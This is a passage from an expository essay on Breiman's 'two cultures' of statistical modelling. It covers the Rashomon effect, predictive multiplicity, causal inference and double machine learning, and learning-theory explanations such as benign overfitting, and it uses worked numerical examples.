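He defended complex models by comparing them to physics. General relativity is harder to understand than Newton's laws, but physicists accept the complexity and extract what information they can. The comparison leaves out the Rashomon effect. Physicists had one well-tested set of equations, whereas an analyst with a hundred accurate forests must choose which one to draw information from.

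### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman's two ideas are incompatible. If a problem has a large Rashomon set, she writes, some of the models in it are likely to be simple, and the analyst can have accuracy and interpretability together. Her explanation starts with noise:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
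2. Complex models then do worse on new data, and the analyst sees this in the test results.
3. The analyst moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models are about equally good.
4. Simple functions can approximate many complex ones, so a large enough region of good complex models will probably contain a simple one.

Noisier data leave more room for simple models. The expected squared error of any fixed rule is the noise variance plus the rule's average squared distance from the true averages. Suppose an analyst accepts any rule whose error is within 1% of the lowest possible. If the noise variance is 80, the average squared distance can be as high as 0.8, so an acceptable rule can typically miss the true averages by up to about 0.9. If the noise variance is 1, it can miss them by only 0.1. A straight line may therefore be good enough to replace a gentle curve in the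 first problem but not in the second.

Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of simplicity was too narrow. Breiman had in mind linear equations and the trees grown by his own 1984 algorithm, which picks the best split at each step without searching for the best tree overall. Modern programs can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes, and can list all the good ones. Rudin also counts generalised additive models as simple. These add up a separate curve for each variable, so the predicted risk of reoffending, for example, can fall with age and then level off. Hoadley's scorecards are models of this kind.

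Rudin's evidence comes partly from a project, begun in 2007, to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and details of cables dating from the 1880s. Boosted trees and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression, which the power engineers could understand. Their comments helped her team correct the data and improve the accuracy. She also cites Hoadley's Fat Scorecard. Breiman had dismissed Fair, Isaac's success as an exception, but Rudin considers it the norm for noisy problems.

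Most of the other studies Rudin cites are by her own group, so comparisons by other researchers are a useful check. Simple regressions did about as well as more complex models in the Fragile Families Challenge and in the fair comparisons in the medical review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which supports her view. But pretrained models such as TabPFN now rank above older methods on many noisy tables, so her statement that complex neural networks have not made a dent in many noisy problems "because they can't" is too strong.

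Her main claim can still hold despite this, because a ranking shows which model did best but not by how much. On the small diabetes dataset where TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees, the gap in AUC was only 0.014, so the two models belong to the same Rashomon set if the margin is 0.02 but not if it is 0.01. The analyst chooses that margin, so whether a simple model is "equally accurate" may depend on the analyst's choice.

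Rudin concedes that the argument does not cover problems with little noise, such as those in vision and language, where very complex networks dominate. She also accepts that many noisy problems need a model somewhat more complex than a linear equation, though not much more. The argument also requires that simple functions can approximate the good complex ones, which is not guaranteed. Many forests were accurate on the prostate data, but the lasso predicted much less well. Those data had little noise, and some other simple model might have done better, but having many good models did not mean that a standard simple method would find one.

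A simple model from a large Rashomon set is only one of many, so it is no more likely than the others to be a true account of the data. Rudin accepts this. To find out which variables matter, she would measure each variable's importance across many good models, fitted to many resamples of the data, rather than use the simple model alone.

### When two models disagree about a patient

A large Rashomon set helps an analyst who wants a simple model, but it creates a difficulty for the people whose cases are decided using the model. For example, 1,000 patients might each have had two blood tests, A and B, with results that are either high or low. Model A uses only test A, and model B uses only test B. Each model estimates a patient's risk of death as the death rate among all patients with the same result on its test.

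| Test A | Test B | Patients | Deaths | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 200 | 160 | 70% | 70% |
| High | Low | 100 | 50 | 70% | 11% |
| Low | High | 100 | 50 | 11% | 70% |
| Low | Low | 600 | 30 | 11% | 11% |

If a risk above 50% counts as a prediction of death, each model is wrong for 170 patients, an error rate of 17%. Comparing their accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other, even though they make opposite predictions for 200 patients.

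A data modeller of Cox's kind would look for a reason to prefer one test, such as evidence that it measures the disease more directly, and would probably also want an equation that included both tests and gave the uncertainty in each coefficient. Breiman would combine the models. Averaging them gives all 200 patients a risk of about 41%, so their predictions no longer depend on which model the hospital happened to buy. But half of these patients died, so 41% is too low. (A random forest with access to both tests could do better by splitting on one and then the other.)

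Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, propose using the disagreement between models to find where they are wrong. Among the 100 patients with a high A and a low B, model A predicts 70 deaths and model B predicts 11. They cannot both be right, and since 50 of the patients died, both are wrong. The analyst corrects the predictions for this group, then looks for another large group on which the models differ. Each correction reduces the squared error, so the process must eventually end, at which point the two models agree about almost everyone.

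In the example, both models end up giving a 50% risk to all 200 disputed patients. They still give 70% to the patients with two high results, of whom 80% died. The method did not check that group because the models' predictions for it matched. Roth and colleagues state that they can guarantee that the models will agree, but not that their predictions will be correct.

They conclude that two models cannot at once be equally accurate, impossible to improve and substantially different. Researchers keep finding equally accurate models that differ substantially because they search within a fixed class, such as linear rules or small trees, and the corrected model may lie outside it. The method also needs enough data on each group where the models disagree. If there had been ten patients with a high A and a low B instead of 100, five deaths would have been weak evidence against a risk of 70%.

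Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, turn this into a practical procedure and add a correction for errors that the models share. For each new patient, they look at similar patients in held-out data, and if a model's predictions for them are mostly too high or mostly too low, they adjust it. An analyst can then fit one interpretable model to the reconciled predictions. Their third technique is harder to accept because it reverses the recorded outcome of training cases that the good models, on average, confidently get wrong. This makes sense if the record is a mistake, but in a noisy problem the record may be correct, since some patients with good test results do die.

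Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measured how common such disagreements are in eight datasets on whether people accused or convicted of crimes in the United States would be rearrested or miss a court date. They used only linear rules with about 20 inputs, so the disagreements were not caused by complexity. In one dataset, the best rule was wrong for about a third of people. Switching to a rule one percentage point less accurate could change the prediction for 17% of people, and 44% received a conflicting prediction from at least one rule within that margin. Across the eight datasets, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 4% to 53%.

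These are worst cases, because Marx and colleagues searched for the rules that conflicted most. When they compared 1,100 ordinary penalised logistic regressions, the figures fell from 17% and 44% to 7% and 10%. In a dataset on violent crime, African-Americans were also more likely than white people to receive conflicting predictions (73% compared with 37%).

Two yes-or-no predictions about the same person can differ only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people on whom two models disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Less accurate models can therefore disagree on more people. In the blood-test example, the limit is 34%, and the models actually disagree on 20%.

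*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that when accurate models strongly disagree about a person, they arguably cannot make a reliable prediction for that person. It proposes measuring such disagreement under the European Union's AI Act. The blood-test example fits this argument, since the models disagreed about the patients whose outcomes were hardest to predict. But agreement is weaker evidence of reliability, because Lockfisch and colleagues found medical images that all 50 copies of a network misclassified. They recommend automating only the cases on which many models agree and sending the rest to a doctor.

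Some disagreement will remain even after reconciliation. Roth and colleagues imagine two models that agree about 99% of people, and a person called Kasey in the other 1%. Kasey's true risk remains unknown, but there are so few such people that an institution could have a panel of experts review each case. It could also use whichever prediction is more favourable to Kasey. That would suit a loan applicant, who wants to be approved, but not a hepatitis patient, who could be harmed by either a missed warning or a false alarm.

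## Causal questions and prediction under changed conditions

A hospital that predicts deaths among patients like those in its records may have little reason to care which of several accurate models it uses. Cox's most serious objection to Breiman was that much prediction is about conditions that differ from those in the data. One example in his comment on Breiman's article was how variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease linked to eating beef from infected cattle, would progress in the United Kingdom. Another was how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays.

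Cox argued that predictions under changed conditions become "more and more tentative" without some understanding of the underlying process and other sources of information. Breiman quoted the passage in his reply and added, "I agree." He accepted that when a policy decision cannot wait, it is reasonable to build a model from the available data, scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject.

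Breiman classed these examples as cases of too little data. That is true of vCJD, since nobody in 2001 had records of the epidemic's later stages, but not of the X-rays. A complete record of every X-ray in the country would show how often cancer followed. But people have X-rays partly because a doctor suspects something is wrong, so a high cancer rate among them could come from the radiation or from the reasons for the X-ray. More records of the same kind would not separate these two explanations.

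### Observing a treatment and imposing it

Statisticians write P(y | x) for the probability of an outcome y among cases observed to have the input x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone sets the input to x, whatever it would otherwise have been.

The two can differ greatly. For example, a hypothetical hospital has records of 2,000 patients, and its doctors gave a certain drug mostly to the severely ill.

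| Severity | Drug | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 800 | 320 | 40% |
| Severe | No | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| Mild | Yes | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Mild | No | 800 | 80 | 10% |

Of the 1,000 patients who took the drug, 33% died, compared with 18% of the 1,000 who did not. A model whose only input is whether a patient took the drug will predict these two risks, and its predictions will be right for later patients as long as doctors keep prescribing in the same way. The model would be well calibrated on a held-out test set.

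A manager who took the difference for the effect of the drug would stop using it and expect the hospital's death rate to fall from 25.5% to 18%. In fact it would rise to 30%, because the drug lowers the death rate in both groups. Severity is a confounder, which means that it affects both who gets the treatment and who dies. To predict the result of a new policy, the analyst has to weight the two severity groups by their share of all patients, which is half each:

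P(death | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%

P(death | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%

The observed 33% is an average of the same two death rates, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, the shares of each severity group among patients who took the drug. With the right weights, and assuming that severity is the only confounder, the drug reduces the risk of death by 7.5 percentage points.

Adding severity to the model would improve both its accuracy and its advice, but adding other variables can improve accuracy while making the advice worse. Suppose the drug works by reducing the amount of virus in the blood, and the records include a virus count taken a week later. Adding the count might make the predictions even more accurate, but the model would then compare patients who ended up with the same count, so the drug could seem to do nothing.

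Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, describe an even simpler case, in which the outcome causes the input. Jaundice, for example, predicts liver disease well, but hiding the yellow skin would not help the liver. They point out that people can mistake a predictor for a cause with any model. A random forest's importance scores look much like regression coefficients, and they suspect that people often read these scores as measures of causal importance, though they have not checked. Using a black-box model therefore does not prevent the kind of error that Breiman criticised in the salary study.

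### Pearl's second reading of Breiman

Pearl (2020) writes in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* that when Breiman's article came out, he thought it separated models that describe data from models of how nature produces them. On rereading it, he concluded that both cultures only describe data, differing in whether people can interpret their models. For example, a regression of salary on gender and a random forest trained on the same university personnel files both summarise how pay varied in those files, but neither can show what would happen if the university changed its pay rules.

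Breiman's wording partly supports this reading, because he defined information as learning how nature is "associating" responses with inputs. But the reading leaves out data models like the physiologists' glucose simulator, which also describes what a different dose of insulin would do.

Pearl presents Cox as an ally who wanted descriptions of data that are "potentially causal". But Cox was more cautious than the quotation suggests. He added in the same sentence that a single type of study can rarely establish causality, and that such conclusions are at best somewhat tentative.

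Pearl's post also includes emails with Ying Nian Wu, a statistician at the same university, who argued that all models predict future observations. On this view, a causal model just predicts P(y | do(x)), and the new cases come from a different distribution than the training data because the intervention has changed how x arises. Wu added that even Newton's and Einstein's theories are illusions about how nature works, learned from data and useful for extrapolating.

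Pearl replied that putting all models in one category hides whether a model can answer the analyst's question and where its information has to come from. He sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the Ladder of Causation: association, intervention, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Answering a question at any level takes information from that level or a higher one. A policy question therefore requires either experimental data or assumptions about what an experiment would show.

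Wu closed by proposing a consensus that the division between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) is deeper and more precise than the one between fitting data and understanding nature. The hospital example fits this view. The claim that 22.5% of patients would die if all of them took the drug is a prediction, and the hospital could test it by treating everyone. But it could not test the claim on held-out records, because doctors chose who took the drug in those cases too.

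Pearl went further and called machine-learning research on transferring models to new conditions futile, arguing that non-experimental data cannot support the extrapolation. This is too sweeping, because an added assumption can sometimes justify the extrapolation. If 90% of the patients at a second hospital are severely ill, but the death rates within each group are the same as at the first, an analyst can reweight those rates to predict that 36.5% of patients there would die if everyone got the drug. The analyst cannot confirm from the first hospital's records that its death rates carry over.

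### Why more data may not help

In *Statistics in the Age of AI*, Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove that some questions would stay unanswered even with unlimited data and computing power. Their result depends on identification. A quantity is identified if it has the same value in all states of the world that would produce the same distribution of data.

Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. Its files then show only that half the patients took the drug, and that 33% of those patients and 18% of the others died. At least two states of the world would produce exactly these files:

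- **Helpful drug:** doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients, as in the table, and it lowers the risk of death by 7.5 points.
- **Harmful drug:** doctors gave the drug at random, and it raises the risk by 15 points.

Statisticians call a method consistent if, given enough data, its estimate is almost certain to be as close to the truth as anyone could ask. The proposition is that no method can be consistent in both of these states. With the hospital's numbers, the proof runs as follows:

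1. The two true values, −7.5 and +15, are 22.5 points apart. Draw an interval of 10 points on either side of each, from −17.5 to 2.5 and from 5 to 25. The intervals do not overlap.
2. If the drug is helpful and the method is consistent, the probability that its estimate falls in the lower interval approaches 1 as the data grow.
3. If the drug is harmful and the method is consistent, the probability that its estimate falls in the upper interval approaches 1.
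4. The files have the same distribution in either case, so the method's estimates do too. Both probabilities therefore belong to the same estimates.
5. An estimate cannot fall in two separate intervals at once, so the probabilities can never add up to more than 1. If both approached 1, they would add up to nearly 2, which is impossible.

The proof does not depend on how the method works, so it applies equally to a logistic regression, a random forest and any future AI system. It therefore gives no reason to prefer either of Breiman's cultures.

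Sosa and Betancourt list several possible solutions: information from a new study design, stronger assumptions, outside evidence, a different question, or a range of values instead of a single estimate. The hospital could run a randomised trial, in which chance alone decides who gets the drug. It could also start recording severity, but it would have to assume that there is no other confounder. Reporting a range requires no such assumption, but the range is very wide. At one extreme, every untreated patient would have survived with the drug and every treated patient would have died without it. At the other, every untreated patient would have died with the drug and every treated patient would have survived without it. The files are therefore compatible with any effect from a reduction of 42.5 points to an increase of 57.5.

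### The econometric view

Economists often want to know the effect of a policy but seldom have a trial to measure it. Athey and Imbens (2019), in *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About*, start from Breiman's article and repeat his call for a more diverse set of tools. They write that statistics had largely accepted machine learning by then, so his description no longer fit the field, but that economics had been slower. They attribute much of the delay to culture. Economics journals expect methods with proven properties in large samples, and many machine-learning algorithms do not naturally have them.

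Econometricians begin by choosing an estimand, the quantity they want to estimate, such as the average effect of a training programme on earnings. They usually take the model equation as given, for example from economic theory, and textbooks give little attention to checking it on new data. Athey and Imbens want economists to value out-of-sample accuracy more, and not to dismiss a method just because nobody can yet calculate a confidence interval for it. But they warn that off-the-shelf algorithms often need to be adapted carefully to the causal structure of an economic problem.

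Athey and Imbens's treatment of decision trees is a simple example. The algorithm chooses a split because the outcomes on its two sides differ in the sample, so the averages in the leaves tend to be too extreme. They suggest growing the tree on half the data and calculating the leaf averages from the other half. This removes the bias and allows a confidence interval for each leaf.

They also describe a conflict between accurate prediction and valid inference. One way to estimate a curve is to average the outcomes of nearby cases. The neighbourhood that predicts best is wide enough to leave some bias, and this bias invalidates the standard confidence intervals. A narrower neighbourhood makes the intervals valid but the predictions worse.

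### Double machine learning, step by step

Double machine learning gives each culture a separate job. A data model defines the effect to be estimated, and algorithms handle everything else. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, use this equation as their main example:

outcome = θ × treatment + g(x) + noise

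Here θ is the effect of the treatment, and g is an unknown function of the other variables, x. A second unknown function, m(x), gives the expected treatment given x. The analyst is interested only in θ, so the estimates of g and m need not be interpretable.

The obvious approach, subtracting a random forest's estimate of g from the outcome and regressing what is left on the treatment, can give badly biased estimates. Chernozhukov and colleagues found this in simulated data that should have suited a forest, with a smooth g that depended on only a few variables. Flexible algorithms reduce variance in ways that introduce some bias. If a forest underestimates the extra risk of severely ill patients, for example, some of that risk stays in the outcome. Most of these patients took the drug, so the regression attributes that risk to the drug.

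The version of double machine learning that regresses residuals on residuals avoids most of this bias:

1. Divide the cases at random into several groups, or folds. Five or ten is usual.
2. Set one fold aside. On the others, train one model to predict the outcome from x and another to predict the treatment from x.
3. For each case in the fold set aside, subtract the predicted outcome from the actual one and the predicted treatment from the actual one. These differences are the residuals.
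4. Repeat until every case has residuals from models that were trained without it.
5. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimate of θ, and the usual formula gives its standard error.

The slope is the sum of T × R over all cases divided by the sum of T², where T is a case's treatment residual and R is its outcome residual. In the hospital example, treatment is 1 if the patient received the drug and 0 otherwise, and the outcome is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise. If severity is recorded and the predictions are ideal, the expected treatment is 0.8 for severe patients and 0.2 for mild ones, and the expected outcome is 0.42 for severe patients and 0.09 for mild ones.

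| Patients | T | Average R |
|---|---|---|
| 800 severe, drug | 0.2 | −0.02 |
| 200 severe, no drug | −0.8 | 0.08 |
| 200 mild, drug | 0.8 | −0.04 |
| 800 mild, no drug | −0.2 | 0.01 |

The sums are −24 and 320, and −24/320 is −0.075, the same reduction of 7.5 points as before. (The match is exact because treatment varies equally in the two groups. In general, the regression gives more weight to groups in which it varies more.)

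Modelling the treatment as well as the outcome helps because the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. With n = 10,000 cases, an error that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) is about 0.1. The product of two such errors is about 0.01, equal to 1/√n, the rate at which ordinary sampling error shrinks. Each model's error can therefore shrink quite slowly, as long as it shrinks slightly faster than n^(−1/4). The separate folds deal with overfitting, since a model trained on a patient's own outcome would fit some of that patient's noise and distort the residual.

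Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, tested both ingredients on simulated data based on 9,915 American households. They estimated how much eligibility for a 401(k), a workplace pension plan, adds to a household's financial assets. The true average effect in the simulation was about $6,889. For a yes–no treatment like this, double machine learning uses a different formula to combine the outcome and treatment models, but the principle is the same.

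| Models used | Separate folds | Average bias | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | Yes | $756 | 85% |
| Outcome only | Yes | $595 | 83% |
| Both | No | $142 | 91% |
| Both (double machine learning) | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |

Using both models made a larger difference here than using separate folds, but the folds were essential in another of their simulations. There, the analyst used boosted trees to predict the treatment from 200 candidate instruments, which are variables that can affect the outcome only through the treatment. The 95% intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 runs without separate folds, whereas 96% of the intervals contained it when the analyst used them.

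### What accuracy can check

Held-out accuracy is still useful in this method for checking the two prediction models. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, to test whether better-paid tasks are taken sooner. They used a language model to adjust for the wording of each task and tried 12 algorithms for the prediction steps. For each 1% increase in pay, the estimated change in the time before a task was taken ranged from a 3.9% decrease to a 2.1% increase.

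Both extremes came from neural networks that explained less than 4% of the variation in time on held-out tasks. Boosted trees explained about 85% of it, and their estimates of the reduction in time were all between 0.04% and 0.06%. Here Breiman's criterion, predictive accuracy, clearly showed which results to discard.

It is less useful for choosing among good models. Bonvini and colleagues explain that the settings that predict best are not always best for estimating the effect. Often the models should follow the data more closely than they would for prediction, because this reduces bias, and the extra variance partly averages out in the final estimate. How closely they should follow the data depends on how smooth the unknown functions are, and different choices can lead to widely different estimates. When they wrote in 2021, how to make this choice from the data was still largely an open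 problem.

As with the T-learner, the predictions in double machine learning, however accurate, cannot be used to test whether treatment was as good as random among cases with the same recorded variables. In the hospital without severity records, the best possible predictions are 33% and 18% whether the drug helps or harms patients. Ahrens and colleagues therefore write that double machine learning is "not a panacea", and that it is useful only after the analyst has defined the effect and justified the assumptions that link it to the data.

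The method also needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being treated and some chance of going untreated. High accuracy in predicting treatment can be a sign that overlap is missing. If doctors gave the drug to every severe patient and no mild one, a model could predict treatment perfectly, but all the treatment residuals would be zero and the slope would be 0/0.

For Cox's X-ray question, an analyst could use double machine learning to adjust for age, symptoms and medical history. The estimate would be right only if those variables covered every reason for getting an X-ray that is also related to cancer. Someone would also have to specify which X-rays doctors would stop ordering, because cutting routine dental images by a tenth would have a different effect from cutting full-body scans by a tenth.

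## Whether statistical theory explains why machine learning works

Double machine learning gives valid confidence intervals only if the errors of its two prediction models shrink fast enough as the data grow. Showing that a random forest or a neural network meets this condition requires theory about algorithms, which Breiman wanted instead of the theory about data models he found in the statistics journals. Theory about algorithms studies how accurately they predict, whether they converge, and why some do better than others, and it assumes only that the cases are i.i.d.

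The 1984 book on decision trees contains a proof that a tree's error approaches the lowest possible error as the sample grows, but the proof doesn't give the error for a finite sample, such as one of 155 patients. In his last paper before the 2001 article, Breiman headed a section "My kingdom for some good theory", because no finite-sample theory explained why boosting worked so well.

### A guarantee from independent cases

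The simplest theory for finite samples takes only a few lines. Suppose a doctor writes down one prediction rule before seeing any data and then tries it on n patients. The rule's error rate in the sample is an average of n independent zeros and ones. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the probability that the true error is more than ε above this average:

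probability ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The inequality no longer applies if the doctor chooses the rule after looking at the data, because the rule that looks best may just have been lucky. The remedy is to allow for every rule the doctor might have chosen:

1. List the M candidate rules before looking at the data.
2. For each rule, the probability that its sample error is misleading by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).
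3. The probability that at least one of the M rules is misleading is at most the sum of these, M × e^(−2nε²). This step is known as the union bound.
4. Set this equal to a small probability δ and solve for ε.

The result is a margin of

ε = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of whichever rule the doctor picks is at most its training error plus this margin. The table gives the margin in percentage points for δ = 5%.

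| Candidate rules | 155 patients | 15,500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 17.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.3 | 2.3 |

Under the guarantee, a rule picked from a million candidates could make no errors on the 155 hepatitis patients and still have a true error of 23%, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone. The guarantee becomes useful with a hundred times as many patients. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a thousandfold increase in candidates widens it by far less than a thousandfold. The guarantee is pessimistic for most problems because it has to hold for every possible distribution of patients.

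### Vapnik's capacity

Logistic regression has infinitely many possible coefficients, so M is infinite and the formula fails. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem by counting the ways a set of rules can label the given cases. A straight line can produce all eight possible labellings of three points on a page, if the points are not in a row. It can produce at most 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, 92 of the 1,024 labellings of ten points, and 9,902 of the roughly 10³⁰ labellings of 100 points.

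The capacity, or VC dimension, of a set of rules is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 3 for lines on a page and 20 for linear rules with the 19 hepatitis inputs. The central theorem, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, is that a set of rules has a guarantee of this kind, valid for all distributions, if and only if its capacity is finite. Capacity is not the same as the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, but their capacity is infinite because an analyst can fit any labelling of suitably placed points by making α large enough.

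Breiman was most impressed by a bound that Vapnik derived for support vector machines. The support vectors are the training cases closest to the boundary between the two classes, and they alone determine where it lies. If a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, then

average generalization error ≤ average number of support vectors / (N − 1)

where the averages are over training sets of N cases. The idea behind it is to leave out one case and refit. If that case was not a support vector, the boundary stays where it was and the case is still on the correct side. Only support vectors can therefore become errors. With 10,001 cases and an average of 300 support vectors, the bound is 3%.

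The number of inputs does not appear in the bound. This mattered to Breiman because the usual advice was to delete variables, whereas support vector machines add them. By his count, 30 variables give about 40,000 inputs once the analyst includes products of up to four variables. He acknowledged that adding inputs tends to increase the number of support vectors, and that the guarantee is lost if there are too many support vectors.

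Cox was less impressed by perfect separation. Statisticians knew from logistic regression that it often occurs with many variables, and they regarded the resulting boundary as unstable. He suspected that cross-validation might give "a quite misleading illusion of stability" in such cases, although he accepted that the question would have to be settled separately for each application.

This theory belongs to both fields. Hoeffding's inequality is a statement about sample averages, much like a confidence interval, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis published their theorem in a probability journal in 1971. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant added the requirement that a program be able to find a good rule in a reasonable time, a question statisticians had seldom studied.

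Statisticians later supplied much of the theory that Breiman's random forests lacked. Mentch and Hooker describe proofs that predictions from very similar forests converge to the true averages, and that predictions from slightly modified forests are approximately normally distributed across samples. Progress was slow because the algorithm uses the data to choose each split. Theory for boosting was still rudimentary when Mentch and Hooker wrote in 2021.

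The existing proofs also do not show that forests converge fast enough for double machine learning. Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper "Statistical Modeling"*, tested a method of that kind with random forests on simulated data with 200 variables. The method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 18.5% of simulations with 1,000 cases and 0.1% with 6,000. With more data, the estimates became more precise but stayed centred on the wrong value.

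### Efron's hidden bias

Efron approached the new algorithms from the theory of estimation. He called the twentieth century "100 years of unbiasedness", because most statistical theory dealt with estimates that are right on average. Such estimates work well only when there are many cases for each parameter. The new algorithms sometimes had more adjustable parameters than cases but still predicted well.

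Efron concluded that these methods must rely on biased estimates unless the trade-off between bias and variance had been suspended. An analyst might introduce the bias openly by penalising large coefficients, or less obviously by pruning a large tree. With support vector machines, he said, the bias came in "surreptitiously", but "it has to be lurking somewhere inside the theory".

Breiman found the remark about parameters perplexing, since a random forest has only one setting to adjust and a support vector machine has one or two. He was counting the settings that an analyst chooses, whereas Efron seems to have meant the quantities that an algorithm fits. On bias, Breiman agreed it was surprising that methods could handle thousands of variables with little loss of accuracy. He added, "It is not voodoo statistics", and pointed to some simple theory of his own about random forests. The low variance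 of averaged trees partly explained the accuracy of forests, but not how a single large neural network could predict well.

### Networks that fit random labels

Networks grew much larger after 2012, and Efron's question became harder to avoid. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They replaced the training labels with random ones and trained again without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images was 90%, the same as guessing.

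This is a serious problem for explanations based on capacity. Both experiments used the same network and the same number of images, and both reached zero training error. A bound that depends only on these facts must give the same margin for both. That margin has to be at least 90 points to cover the random labels, so the bound cannot explain why the error was low with the real labels.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the bias came from standard methods of discouraging overfitting. When they switched off three of these, including a penalty on large weights, the networks still predicted nearly as well on real labels.

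In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they named double descent. As a model gets larger, its test error first falls and then rises, as the theory of overfitting predicts. The error peaks at about the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit the training data perfectly. It then falls again as the model grows further, sometimes below its first minimum. Belkin and colleagues found this pattern in both neural networks and collections of decision trees.

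Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces the pattern back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. Its interpretation is disputed. As Sterkenburg and colleagues note, Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that several of the examples become an ordinary U-shaped curve if one measures a model's size by its effective number of parameters, but their analysis did not cover deep networks.

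### Where the bias sits in least squares

Linear regression is simple enough to show where the bias comes from. Suppose there is one patient, with inputs 2 and 1 and an outcome of 10. The equation

2w₁ + w₂ = 10

has infinitely many solutions, including (5, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 2). The last of these has the smallest sum of squared coefficients, 20 compared with 25 and 100, so it is the minimum-norm solution.

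Gradient descent, the small-step method used to train neural networks, reaches the same solution if it starts from (0, 0). Each step changes the two coefficients in proportion to the inputs, so w₁ is always twice w₂. If the true coefficients are (5, 0), the method still gives (4, 2) every time, even without a penalty. This is the kind of bias Efron predicted.

A larger example shows how this bias can help. An analyst has 100 cases in which the outcome is x plus noise, each with a variance of 1. The analyst also includes many irrelevant inputs, independent random numbers with a variance of only 0.001. When several equations fit the data exactly, the analyst uses the minimum-norm one. In matrix notation, its coefficients are

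w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

where X has a row for each case and a column for each input. With 10,000 irrelevant inputs, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. XXᵀ is a 100 × 100 table. Each entry compares two cases by multiplying their values on each input and adding up the products.
2. When the table compares a case with itself, the irrelevant inputs add about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.
3. When it compares two different cases, positive and negative products mostly cancel, leaving only about 0.1 in either direction.
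4. The irrelevant inputs therefore have almost the same effect as adding 10 to the diagonal of the table. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients, does exactly this when the penalty is 10.
5. The coefficient of x becomes Σxy / (Σx² + 10), compared with Σxy / Σx² in ordinary regression. Since Σx² is about 100, the average coefficient is about 100/110, or 0.91, when the true value is 1.

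The other 10,000 coefficients fit the noise in the training data. Each is tiny, and their contributions to a new prediction largely cancel, adding only about 0.01 to the expected squared error. The next table gives approximate results for different numbers of irrelevant inputs. The noise alone contributes an error of 1, and always predicting zero would give an error of 2.

| Irrelevant inputs | Exact fit to training data | Average coefficient of x | Expected squared error |
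|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 50 | No | 1.00 | 2.06 |
| 90 | No | 1.00 | 12.4 |
| 110 | Yes | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.91 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.26 |
| 1,000,000 | Yes | 0.09 | 1.83 |

The error rises towards the interpolation threshold, where the only equations that fit have wildly large coefficients. It then falls, because with more inputs to choose from there are exact fits with smaller coefficients. With 10,000 irrelevant inputs, the equation fits 100 noisy outcomes perfectly and still predicts almost as well as the regression on x alone. After that the hidden penalty becomes too strong and the error rises again. (The second descent never gets below 1.01 here because the extra inputs contain no information. In a real problem they may contain some.)

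Peter Bartlett, who holds posts in both statistics and computer science at Berkeley, and three colleagues worked out when this can happen in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020). Broadly, the data must have many more unimportant directions than cases, so that the noise spreads thinly across them. Trevor Hastie and colleagues derived how the error changes with the number of inputs per case in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2022).

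Efron was right about this example. The bias lies in how the method chooses among equations that fit equally well, so it would not appear in the formula for the training error. But the bias helps only because the informative input, x, varies much more than the others. If the outcome depended on one of the 10,000 small inputs instead, the method would estimate that input's coefficient at about 1% of its true value.

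### Whether deep learning is still mysterious

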